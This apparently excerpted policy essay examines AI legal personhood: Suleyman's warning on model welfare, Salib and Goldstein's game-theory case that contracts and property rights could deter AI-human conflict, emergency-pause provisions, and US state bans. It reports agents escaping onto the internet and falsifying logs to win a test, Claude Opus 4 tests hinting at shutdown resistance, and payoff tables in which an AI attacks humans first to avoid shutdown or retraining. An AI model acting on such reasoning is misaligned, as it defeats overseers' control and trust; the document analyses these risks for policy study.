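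Public protest can also make deactivation harder, even without legal protection for the AI system. When OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, tried to retire its model GPT-4o, it faced protests and the #Keep4o campaign, according to TuttoTech's *Ecco cosa fa Anthropic con la sua “vecchia” intelligenza artificiale* (2026). Many more people might protest if a popular model had a recognised right to survive, and officials would have to take that into account in an emergency.

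### Suleyman's warning

In *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026), Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, argues that rights and personhood would make AI systems much harder to control, and perhaps impossible to control if the systems believed they were entitled to rights. He criticises Anthropic's interview with Opus 3 and, above all, the document it uses to train Claude, which describes the model's moral status as uncertain. Claude then expresses the same uncertainty, and people take this as a sign that it may have an inner life, when he thinks they are only hearing their own speculation repeated.

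He supports the warning with a recent incident in which about 1,200 AI agents, trying to score well on a test, exchanged more than 70,000 messages, broke out onto the internet and falsified their logs. He asks readers to imagine the same agents believing that people had imprisoned them unjustly. In a later interview, reported in TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026), he ruled out a similar welfare policy at Microsoft while he is there.

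The incident supports Suleyman's worry less than it seems to, because nothing in his account suggests that the agents were defending any rights; they were pursuing a high score. It shows that agents can escape control without legal status or a sense of grievance, but not whether a grievance would have made them worse. His worry is still plausible, because a system that has learned to value its own survival has an extra reason to resist shutdown, as the tests of Claude Opus 4 suggest. Anthropic responds by making retirement gentler, and Suleyman by keeping speculation about models' inner lives out of training. Researchers could compare the two approaches by training otherwise similar models in each way.

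Most of his case is about training rather than legislation. A legislature could let an AI agent own property even if its developer had trained it to describe itself as a tool. His direct argument against granting rights, in a passage quoted in The Tribune's *Will have disastrous impact on humanity* (2026), is that nobody will be able to reverse the decision. This is a serious concern about thick personhood, which the law can almost never withdraw from human beings. Thin personhood is legally easier to repeal, though repeal would be harder in practice if AI persons had become rich.

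### Why each side might strike first

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein (2026), who both also worked on the A-corp proposal, use safety as an argument for giving AI systems legal rights. They argue that a capable AI system without rights has nothing to lose by fighting humans, and that appropriate legal rights would change that.

They are concerned with systems that have goals partly in conflict with ours, can predict our reactions, and have roughly human abilities, so that a fight would be risky for both sides. They exclude GPT-4 because people could turn it off instantly, and they cite OpenAI's January 2026 notice that it was retiring GPT-4o and other older models. The argument also does not apply to a system that could overpower humanity at no risk to itself, since no legal right would restrain it.

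Under current law, the systems they describe would be property. If a system shared only 40% of its owner's goals, the owner would want to replace it with one that shared 80%. The owner would benefit, but everyone would face the danger of retaliation, because police and governments would side with the owner. A system that could foresee this would have a reason to act first.

Salib and Goldstein model humans and AI as two players in a game, each of which can attack the other or leave it alone. A human attack is anything that stops the AI from pursuing its goals, including shutdown, retraining and total control. An AI attack does the same to humans. Each side would try to make its attack permanent to prevent a counterattack. The payoffs in the model are invented numbers, and only their order matters.

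| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

If the humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If they leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. The AI therefore does better by attacking in either case, and so do the humans. Both attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening the AI with punishment would not help, because it already expects people to shut it down.

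### Why a right to survive is not enough

Salib and Goldstein think the obvious remedy, a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed, would probably fail. Humans could still make the AI work for them nearly all the time but would have to treat it somewhat better. In the model, this moves some of the humans' 5,000 in value to the AI.

Suppose the humans transfer 1,500 to the AI. The AI then gets 1,500 by obeying, more than the 1,000 it would get from a war. The humans get 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. Peace is possible, but only while humans exploit the AI. If they became kinder and left it alone, it could gain 5,000 by attacking them.

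The transfer has to satisfy two conditions:

- It must be more than 1,000, or the AI will prefer war.
- It must leave the humans with more than 3,000, or they will prefer to leave the AI alone.

These two conditions are compatible only if a successful surprise attack is worth more than 4,000. If it were worth 3,999, both sides would still have a reason to strike first, but no transfer could satisfy both. The AI would also have reason to doubt the promise, because humans give something up each time they improve its treatment. If its abilities were growing, humans might want to attack while they were still the stronger side.

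Bengio and Elmoznino warn that a right to survival could stop people from shutting down a dangerous system. This result adds to the argument from safety, because in this model such a right may also fail to make the system less dangerous.

### How trade might change the game

Salib and Goldstein would instead give AI systems thin personhood, most importantly the right to make contracts. A contract in which humans and AI systems promised not to destroy each other would be useless, because after a breach there might be no court left to enforce it. But an ordinary court could enforce a small contract, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it likes.

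Property rights would let the AI keep what it earned. It would also need protection from deliberate destruction, since otherwise people could threaten it into accepting any terms. So even this thin form of personhood would limit who could lawfully delete the AI.

In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, while a successful surprise attack is worth 5,000 to the attacker. But trading can continue, whereas an attack ends the game. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001. If both expect to keep trading long enough, neither gains by attacking.

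There is some evidence that trade encourages peace between human groups. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing less religious conflict in Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims. In an experiment, researchers gave some Israelis the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares, and those Israelis became more likely to vote for peace. But these findings may not apply to AI systems, which, unlike human trading partners, could copy themselves overnight or be deleted by the other side.

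### What the argument assumes

Trading must have a very good chance of continuing. Salib and Goldstein leave out any discount for future gains and write that including one would generally just mean that more trades were needed. That is too optimistic. Suppose each trade has a 0.1% chance of being the last, perhaps because a new government might repeal the AI's rights. Each side can then expect 1,000 trades on average, worth 3,000 in total, and attacking for 5,000 looks better. With gains of 3 per trade, the chance of a breakdown must be below 0.06%:

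3 ÷ 5,000 = 0.0006

More valuable trades would make the condition easier to meet. If each were worth 30, the limit would be 0.6%.

Each side must also trust the other. Mutual attack remains stable even when trade is very valuable, because neither side wants to be the only one that holds back. Suppose peaceful trade would bring each side 6,000 in the long run. The AI should trade only if it thinks humans are more than 50% likely to do the same. If trade were worth 14,000, a 10% chance would be enough. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights would help by showing the AI that humans intended to trade.

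People must also have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that they could, even if AI systems became better than us at everything. A tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour still saves money by paying an accountant $300 to do it. Similarly, an AI whose computer chips were fully occupied with valuable work might pay people to maintain its servers. But this works only if the AI is short of something that people do not need. If it were short of energy, which people also need to live, it would have a reason to take ours.

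Finally, the AI must not use its rights to become so powerful that it no longer needs peace. Alexander and Caviola (2026) warn that a rogue agent could use property, contracts and companies to accumulate wealth and power, although they add that a sufficiently powerful one might do so without legal status. Salib and Goldstein would therefore deny AI systems any right to copy themselves freely, improve their own abilities or keep their activities private. Their proposal also depends on people keeping some ability to fight back. They argue that an imperfect off-switch would be enough, as long as it made an attack risky for the AI.

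They consider a war that would destroy 20% of all resources. If humans and the AI each had an even chance of winning the rest, each side could expect 40%, and both would prefer any peaceful division that gave them more. But if the AI had a 90% chance of winning, it could expect 72%, and humans would have to offer it more than that. An off-switch that sometimes worked would lower the AI's chance of winning, and so reduce the share humans would have to offer it for peace.

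The strongest case for AI rights as a safety measure works only if people can still switch AI systems off. It does not justify rights for systems we can already control. Suleyman's example of escaped agents suggests that we can control fewer systems than before, but it does not show that any current system would keep a bargain.

### What a personhood law would have to contain

Emergency shutdown could remain lawful under a personhood statute, but only if legislators provided for it. A law that simply declared AI systems to be persons would leave courts to work out the rules during the emergency. To avoid this, the statute would need at least the following provisions:

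- A regulator could order an immediate pause of every instance of a system, without a hearing, if it had reasonable grounds to expect serious harm.
- Data-centre companies and other hosts would have to obey the order at once, and nobody could sue them for doing so in good faith.
- The order would override the system's property and contracts, so that it could not protect itself by buying its own servers or paying for guaranteed service.
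- An independent court would hear the case within days, with someone to speak for the system, which would stay paused in the meantime.
- The regulator would keep the weights in secure storage. Only a court could order their deletion, unless keeping them was itself dangerous.
- A public fund would pay compensation for mistaken pauses, so that officials did not hesitate for fear of the cost.
- The system could not copy itself without permission, and inspectors would have access to its weights and its activity logs.

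A court could use the same powers after the emergency. Alexander and Caviola suggest that a judge might cut off a lawbreaking AI person's access to computing power, which would make deactivation a penalty under the law instead of an exception to it. Neither these provisions nor a law that treated the system as property would work against a system that had already copied itself beyond anyone's reach.

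These powers partly conflict with the trading argument. If officials could declare an emergency whenever they liked, an AI person would have little reason to rely on its contracts, and striking first might again look better. The difference between pausing and deleting removes much of this conflict. A system paused by mistake loses some time but can then resume trading, whereas a mistaken deletion ends everything it could have gained. The law could therefore make pauses easy to order and deletions hard, provided that the court regularly reviewed long pauses, since a pause that never ended would amount to deletion. The hardest case is a system whose weights are too dangerous to keep, because it would have the most reason to strike before anyone paused it, and the law could not honestly promise that it would survive.

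## What do laws that forbid AI personhood achieve?

A legislature that does not want to write shutdown rules for AI persons can try to prevent AI systems from ever becoming legal persons. Several American states have passed laws to do this. The European Union considered AI personhood and then dropped the idea, which leaves it in almost the same position without such a law.

### Electronic persons in Europe

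On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament adopted its resolution on civil law rules for robots by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions. It asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to examine six options for dealing with the harm that robots cause. Most were financial, such as compulsory insurance and compensation funds. Only the last, meant for "the long run", would have given the most sophisticated robots the status of electronic persons.

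In April 2018 more than 150 experts on AI, robotics, law and ethics published an open letter asking the Commission to reject that option. They argued that no existing model of personhood fitted a robot. A robot with the status of a natural person would acquire human rights, which they thought would conflict with the EU's charter of rights. If it had the status of a company or a trust, it would still need human beings behind it. They also thought that the Parliament had overestimated robots, partly because of science fiction. That complaint is much weaker now, because AI agents do much of what was hypothetical in the resolution. The point about companies and trusts is still stronger, although a foundation that an AI system ran under a court's supervision might be a counterexample.

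The Commission never proposed creating electronic persons. An expert group it appointed concluded in 2019 that the status was unnecessary, because people and existing organizations could be held responsible for the harm that even fully autonomous systems cause. In October 2020 the Parliament itself declared that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience. The EU's AI Act of 2024 places duties on the companies that develop and deploy AI systems, not on the systems themselves.

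The Law Commission of England and Wales has left the question more open. Its 2025 discussion paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the Law*, made no proposals, but it raised AI personhood as a radical way to deal with cases in which nobody is liable for what an AI system does. It also recognised that developers might use AI persons to shield themselves from liability. The Commission doubted that current systems were advanced enough to justify the change, but thought the discussion should start now because AI was developing so quickly.

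### The first American bans

Idaho enacted the first law forbidding AI personhood in March 2022, eight months before the release of ChatGPT, but AI was not its main target. The sponsor, Representative Tammy Nichols, wanted to stop campaigners from protecting animals and natural resources by giving them some of the rights of persons, according to East Idaho News' *Bill would bar Idaho's lands and animals from 'personhood'*. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026), an article in the Wake Forest Law Review, recounts that she warned her colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. Under the Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023), "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects shall not be granted personhood". The law preserves the status of companies, municipalities and other entities that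 Idaho law recognised before July 2022.

Utah followed in 2024 with a law covering eleven kinds of thing, with AI listed first and weather, plants and astronomical objects among the others. Under the Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024), a governmental entity "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" any of them. The bill passed the House by 58 to 11 and the Senate by 19 to 6, on party lines, and a national environmental group asked the governor to veto it, according to KSL's *Utah passes new bill to define personhood amid environmentalist pushback*. The governor signed it. In its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025), the Nonhuman Rights Project, which brought the New York chimpanzee cases, asked a Utah court to declare the law vague and unconstitutional.

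The word "recognize" makes Utah's law stricter than Idaho's. Suppose another state made an AI agent a legal person, and the agent then sued somebody in Idaho. A judge there could say that Idaho was not granting personhood but only accepting a status that already existed, as states routinely do with each other's companies. A judge in Utah would find that argument much harder to make, because accepting an existing status means recognizing it.

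Utah's ban covers both thin and thick personhood, because a neighbouring section of the Utah Code (2024) defines legal personhood as the rights and obligations of an individual or of any other person. But the definition does not specify how many of those rights an entity needs to count as a person. Under Kurki's bundle theory, a statute that only let AI agents hold bank accounts might not make them legal persons, so it might not break the ban.

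A North Dakota bill would have closed that gap by also forbidding "any right personhood entails". As first drafted, it would have denied personhood to corporations and governmental entities too, leaving hardly any legal persons in the state except human beings. Liebman explains that before passing the bill in 2023, legislators replaced the prohibition with a general definition of "person" for interpreting the state's statutes. He therefore counts only Idaho and Utah as having banned AI personhood by 2024, whereas Alexander and Caviola also count North Dakota.

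Tennessee's 2026 law is also a definition. The original bill excluded AI from the terms "person", "life" and "natural person", and it defined a human being as including the unborn from fertilisation. A Senate amendment in April 2026 removed everything except the part that excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and machines from the term "person", according to LegiList's *SB 837* (2025). FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025) records votes of 26 to 6 in the Senate and 93 to 2 in the House.

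A definition governs how judges read a word in existing statutes, while a prohibition limits what officials may do. Neither does much to constrain future legislators, because an ordinary statute cannot normally bind a later legislature. Utah's ban names the legislature among the bodies it restricts, but Utah's lawmakers could still create an AI person by passing another statute.

### Do the bans contradict themselves?

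Liebman, who runs an animal-justice programme at the University of San Francisco, argues that the Idaho and Utah laws fit neither the Orthodox View nor the bundle theory. Utah's sponsor, Walt Brooks, said his bill identifies personhood "as a human being, and that's it", yet companies are still legal persons in Utah. Liebman concludes that personhood has no stable legal meaning and that legislators use the word to settle who matters. He also thinks the laws' supporters relied on apocryphal stories to create a moral panic, and that classing nonhuman beings as nonpersons helps justify violence against them.

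The inconsistency is real, but it mainly affects Brooks's description of his law. A legislature can consistently recognise companies because they are useful and refuse to recognise AI systems because it expects them to cause trouble. The warning about violence is much stronger for animals, which can suffer, than for AI systems, which may not.

*Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an article in the California Law Review, finds a different inconsistency. It reports that the states that deny personhood to AI have also declared embryos to be people. It argues that if embryos deserve personhood because of what they may become, AI systems may deserve it too, since some people predict that these systems will come to share human characteristics. But an embryo remains the same organism as it develops into an adult, whereas a more capable AI system is usually a new model that replaces the old one.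 The potential of future systems is therefore weak evidence that a present one deserves personhood. The comparison also doesn't work against a legislator who considers embryos people because they are human.

### From rivers to marriage and management

Since 2025 these bills have become narrower. An earlier Missouri proposal, summarised in the Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 721*, repeated Utah's list almost word for word. A later one by Senator Mike Moon covers only AI. According to KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations*, it would declare AI nonsentient and bar it from owning property, marrying or managing companies. Wisconsin's bill is similar.

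The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, which Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced in September 2025, contains these rules:

- AI systems are nonsentient "for all purposes under the laws of this state", and nobody may treat them as conscious or self-aware.
- An AI system cannot be the spouse or domestic partner of a human being or of another AI system.
- It cannot own property, and whatever it generates belongs to the person responsible for its "development, deployment, or operation".
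- It cannot be an officer, director or manager of any legal entity.
- It cannot be liable for harm. The owner or user who directed or employed it is responsible, and a developer may be liable for defects.

The other rules do not depend on the declaration about sentience, because a state can forbid AI systems to marry or own land whether or not they feel anything. If evidence that they have feelings emerged, the declaration could stop a court from considering it.

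The property rule would leave it unclear who owns the money an AI system earns. If Tern Freight's rented agent earned $10,000, the AI laboratory would be responsible for the agent's development and Tern for its deployment, but the bill doesn't say which of them would own the money. Jared Hankinson of the Missouri Chamber of Commerce similarly argued that Moon's bill had unclear definitions that would invite lawsuits and discourage investment. Ohio's definition of AI covers any software "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions", which could include a chess program.

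The liability rules would be more useful. After the fire at Tern's depot, the neighbours could hold Tern responsible as the agent's employer. If Tern had put the agent in a subsidiary with only $200,000, the neighbours could still pursue Tern by showing that it had intentionally underfunded the subsidiary to avoid paying. Intention is hard to prove, however. Legislators could enact these rules without mentioning personhood.

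Oklahoma's recent House Bill 3546 follows the older design. It would make clear that AI systems and other nonhuman inanimate objects will not receive personhood, according to the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard AI Safeguards Pass First Committee* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Representative Cody Maynard, put his rules on state agencies' use of AI in a separate bill.

| State | Measure | Position in December 2026 |
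|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Forbids granting personhood to AI, animals, nature and objects | In force since July 2022 |
| North Dakota | General definition of "person" | Law since 2023 |
| Utah | Forbids granting or recognising personhood in AI and ten other categories | In force since May 2024 |
| Tennessee | Excludes AI and machines from the word "person" | In force since April 2026 |
| Ohio | Nonsentience, marriage, property, company office and liability | In a House committee in August; lapses at the end of the year unless it passes |
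| Missouri | Much the same as Ohio's | Did not become law in the 2026 session |
| Wisconsin | Much the same as Ohio's | Failed when the session ended |
| Oklahoma | Forbids personhood for AI and inanimate objects | Reached the Senate in April; did not become law in the 2026 session |
| Kentucky | Would state that AI is not a person | A request for a bill in the 2027 session |

Alexander and Caviola count bills in 12 states since 2022. Their September 2026 list of enacted laws includes only the first four states in the table, and the Missouri and Oklahoma legislatures had finished their regular sessions by then. Wisconsin's Assembly bill had a public hearing in February but no recorded vote, according to the Wisconsin Legislature's *Assembly Bill 959* (2026).

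Most sponsors are Republicans, but some are Democrats. PRIA's *WI SB932* lists Democrat Mark Spreitzer among the sponsors of the Senate version in Wisconsin, and Kentucky's proposal comes from Representative Adrielle Camuel, also a Democrat.

### What the sponsors want

Several sponsors object that AI systems are nonliving things that people made. Maynard told Public Radio Tulsa that AI is a man-made tool and should have no more rights than a hammer. Others put the objection in religious terms. In the Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), Senator Mark Pody wants a line between man-made systems and "God-created life". Claggett appeals to the doctrine that only human beings bear God's image, and says that a donkey able to speak would still not be human. The donkey example does not show that only human beings can be legal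 persons.

Representative Michele Reneau raises the worry about existing persons in the same Tennessee announcement, saying the bill protects inalienable rights that belong to humans. She mentions attempts to run chatbots for public office in Wyoming and abroad. The marriage clauses in Ohio and Wisconsin have a related purpose, which is to keep machines out of human institutions. No jurisdiction allows anyone to marry an AI system, so these clauses would forbid something already legally impossible.

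Claggett also wants to keep humans in control of machines, according to Fox News. Similarly, the Idaho Freedom Foundation supported Idaho's law on the grounds that property rights include the right to own and control animals, natural resources and technology. Both arguments resemble the objection that we must remain free to switch AI systems off. But none of the sponsors discusses how to stop a dangerous system, and a ban on personhood gives officials no power to do so.

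The most common reason for these laws is accountability, which is related to the objection that somebody else controls the AI. Maynard fears that a company would blame its self-driving car for a crash. Camuel wants to prevent criminals from blaming an AI system for their crimes. In LEX 18's *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*, she cites more than 22,000 AI-related complaints to the FBI in 2025, with reported losses of over $893 million.

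This is the best of the reasons, but a short ban does little to address it. Someone who commits fraud with an AI system is already guilty of fraud, just as if they had used a telephone. A ban would defeat the argument that the AI was a separate person and therefore to blame. But while the law treats AI systems as things, a defendant is more likely to argue that nobody could have foreseen what the AI did, and a ban would not defeat that defence. California's rule against blaming an AI system's autonomy deals with it more directly.

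Maynard and Reneau also cite young people who harmed or killed themselves after talking to chatbots. These cases are about unsafe products and the duties of the companies that sell them. A Florida judge allowed a lawsuit over one such death to proceed even though Florida has no exclusion law.

### Judges and AI-run companies

Alexander and Caviola argue that exclusion laws mainly constrain judges, who can develop the law through their decisions in American states. AI systems already had no rights in Idaho before the 2022 ban, so its effect was to prevent courts from recognising an AI person without the legislature. Banteka's survey of the case law suggests that courts were unlikely to do this anyway.

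Reneau thinks elected representatives should decide whether AI systems can be legal persons. In *Machines Are Tools. People Are Persons*, a post on her campaign website, she warns that courts will decide whether advanced AI systems qualify if the law doesn't address the question. Liebman thinks legislatures handled such questions badly in the Idaho and Utah debates, and urges judges not to leave the questions to them. Reneau's view is more convincing for thin personhood, because the case for granting it depends on whether it would be useful to the public. Courts have a stronger claim to decide where a being might have moral status, since that being couldn't vote to correct the legislature's mistakes.

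Exclusion laws mostly do not apply to companies managed by AI agents. In Bayern's ownerless LLC, and in the company that Delaware's draft would create, the legal person is the company and the software is a thing, as Idaho and Utah require. Linda Halsey argued in the Idaho Law Review in 2024 that Idaho should repeal its ban because it conflicts with the personhood of autonomous corporations that operate through AI. The ban and the personhood of such corporations do not contradict each other in law, but they are in tension, since the state refuses to recognise the software but would recognise a company that does whatever the software decides.

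Idaho's wording leaves some doubt about new kinds of company. The sentence that protects existing legal persons covers entities that state law recognised before July 2022, and Delaware's AI company did not exist then. A court would probably decide that such a company was neither AI nor an inanimate object, but an opponent could argue otherwise.

Tennessee's definition might reach further than Reneau intends. She writes that it "does not change corporate law". But if a company statute requires a manager to be a "person", the definition would now prevent an AI agent from holding that position. The owners could avoid this restriction by appointing a human manager who always did what the agent advised.

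Ohio's bill would void any appointment of an AI system as an officer, director or manager. It makes no exception for companies formed in other states, but would be hard to apply to them because courts normally decide who may manage a company by the law of the state where it was formed. The bill also doesn't specify what would happen to contracts the AI system had made, even if a supplier had already delivered the goods. Like Tennessee's definition, it would allow a human director to approve every decision that software made.

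### Are the bans premature?

Alexander and Caviola accept that today's large language models probably should not be legal persons, but they object to deciding now about all future systems and all kinds of rights. Researchers don't know whether AI systems could be conscious, or whether legal duties would make capable agents easier to control, and legislators cannot settle either question by voting. They also complain that the newer bills confuse corporate personhood with human personhood. They would prefer narrow measures, such as a ban on marriage with AI systems, on AI voting or on AI access to the stock market, along with research and small trials of limited legal status.

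The advice about narrow measures is good, but the suggestion that voting might teach AI agents civic norms is much less convincing. An owner who could copy AI voters at will would gain control of an election long before anyone knew whether the agents had learned those norms.

Public opinion is closer to the sponsors' view. In a June 2026 poll, 77% of respondents favoured always treating AI as a tool, while 11% thought it should eventually be eligible for rights. This suggests thick personhood has very little support. The poll is weaker evidence about support for thin personhood, since a company has rights even though it is a tool of its shareholders.

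Alexander and Caviola warn that laws can be difficult to undo. Defenders of the bans can answer that a right is harder to withdraw than a ban. Idaho could repeal its law with one ordinary statute, and nobody would lose any property. If AI persons had spent ten years earning money, lending it and employing people, a state that ended their personhood would have to decide what happened to their assets, debts and staff. The AIs could also demand due process in court and, if they had the vote, vote against the change.

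This answer is strong for political rights and for any right the law could not later take away, but weaker for thin personhood, which a legislature could grant to a few entities for a fixed period, as Delaware's draft would do with its companies. The answer also covers only harms to people. If some future system could suffer, repealing the ban would not make up for harm done to it while the ban was in force. Repeal might also be harder than it looks, because businesses that owned valuable AI systems would have a strong reason to oppose it.

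Legislators could reduce the risk on both sides by giving a ban an expiry date. Delaware's draft has one, but the bans in Idaho and Utah do not. A five-year ban would still stop courts from recognising AI persons during that time, and to renew it, its supporters would have to defend it again with the evidence available by then.
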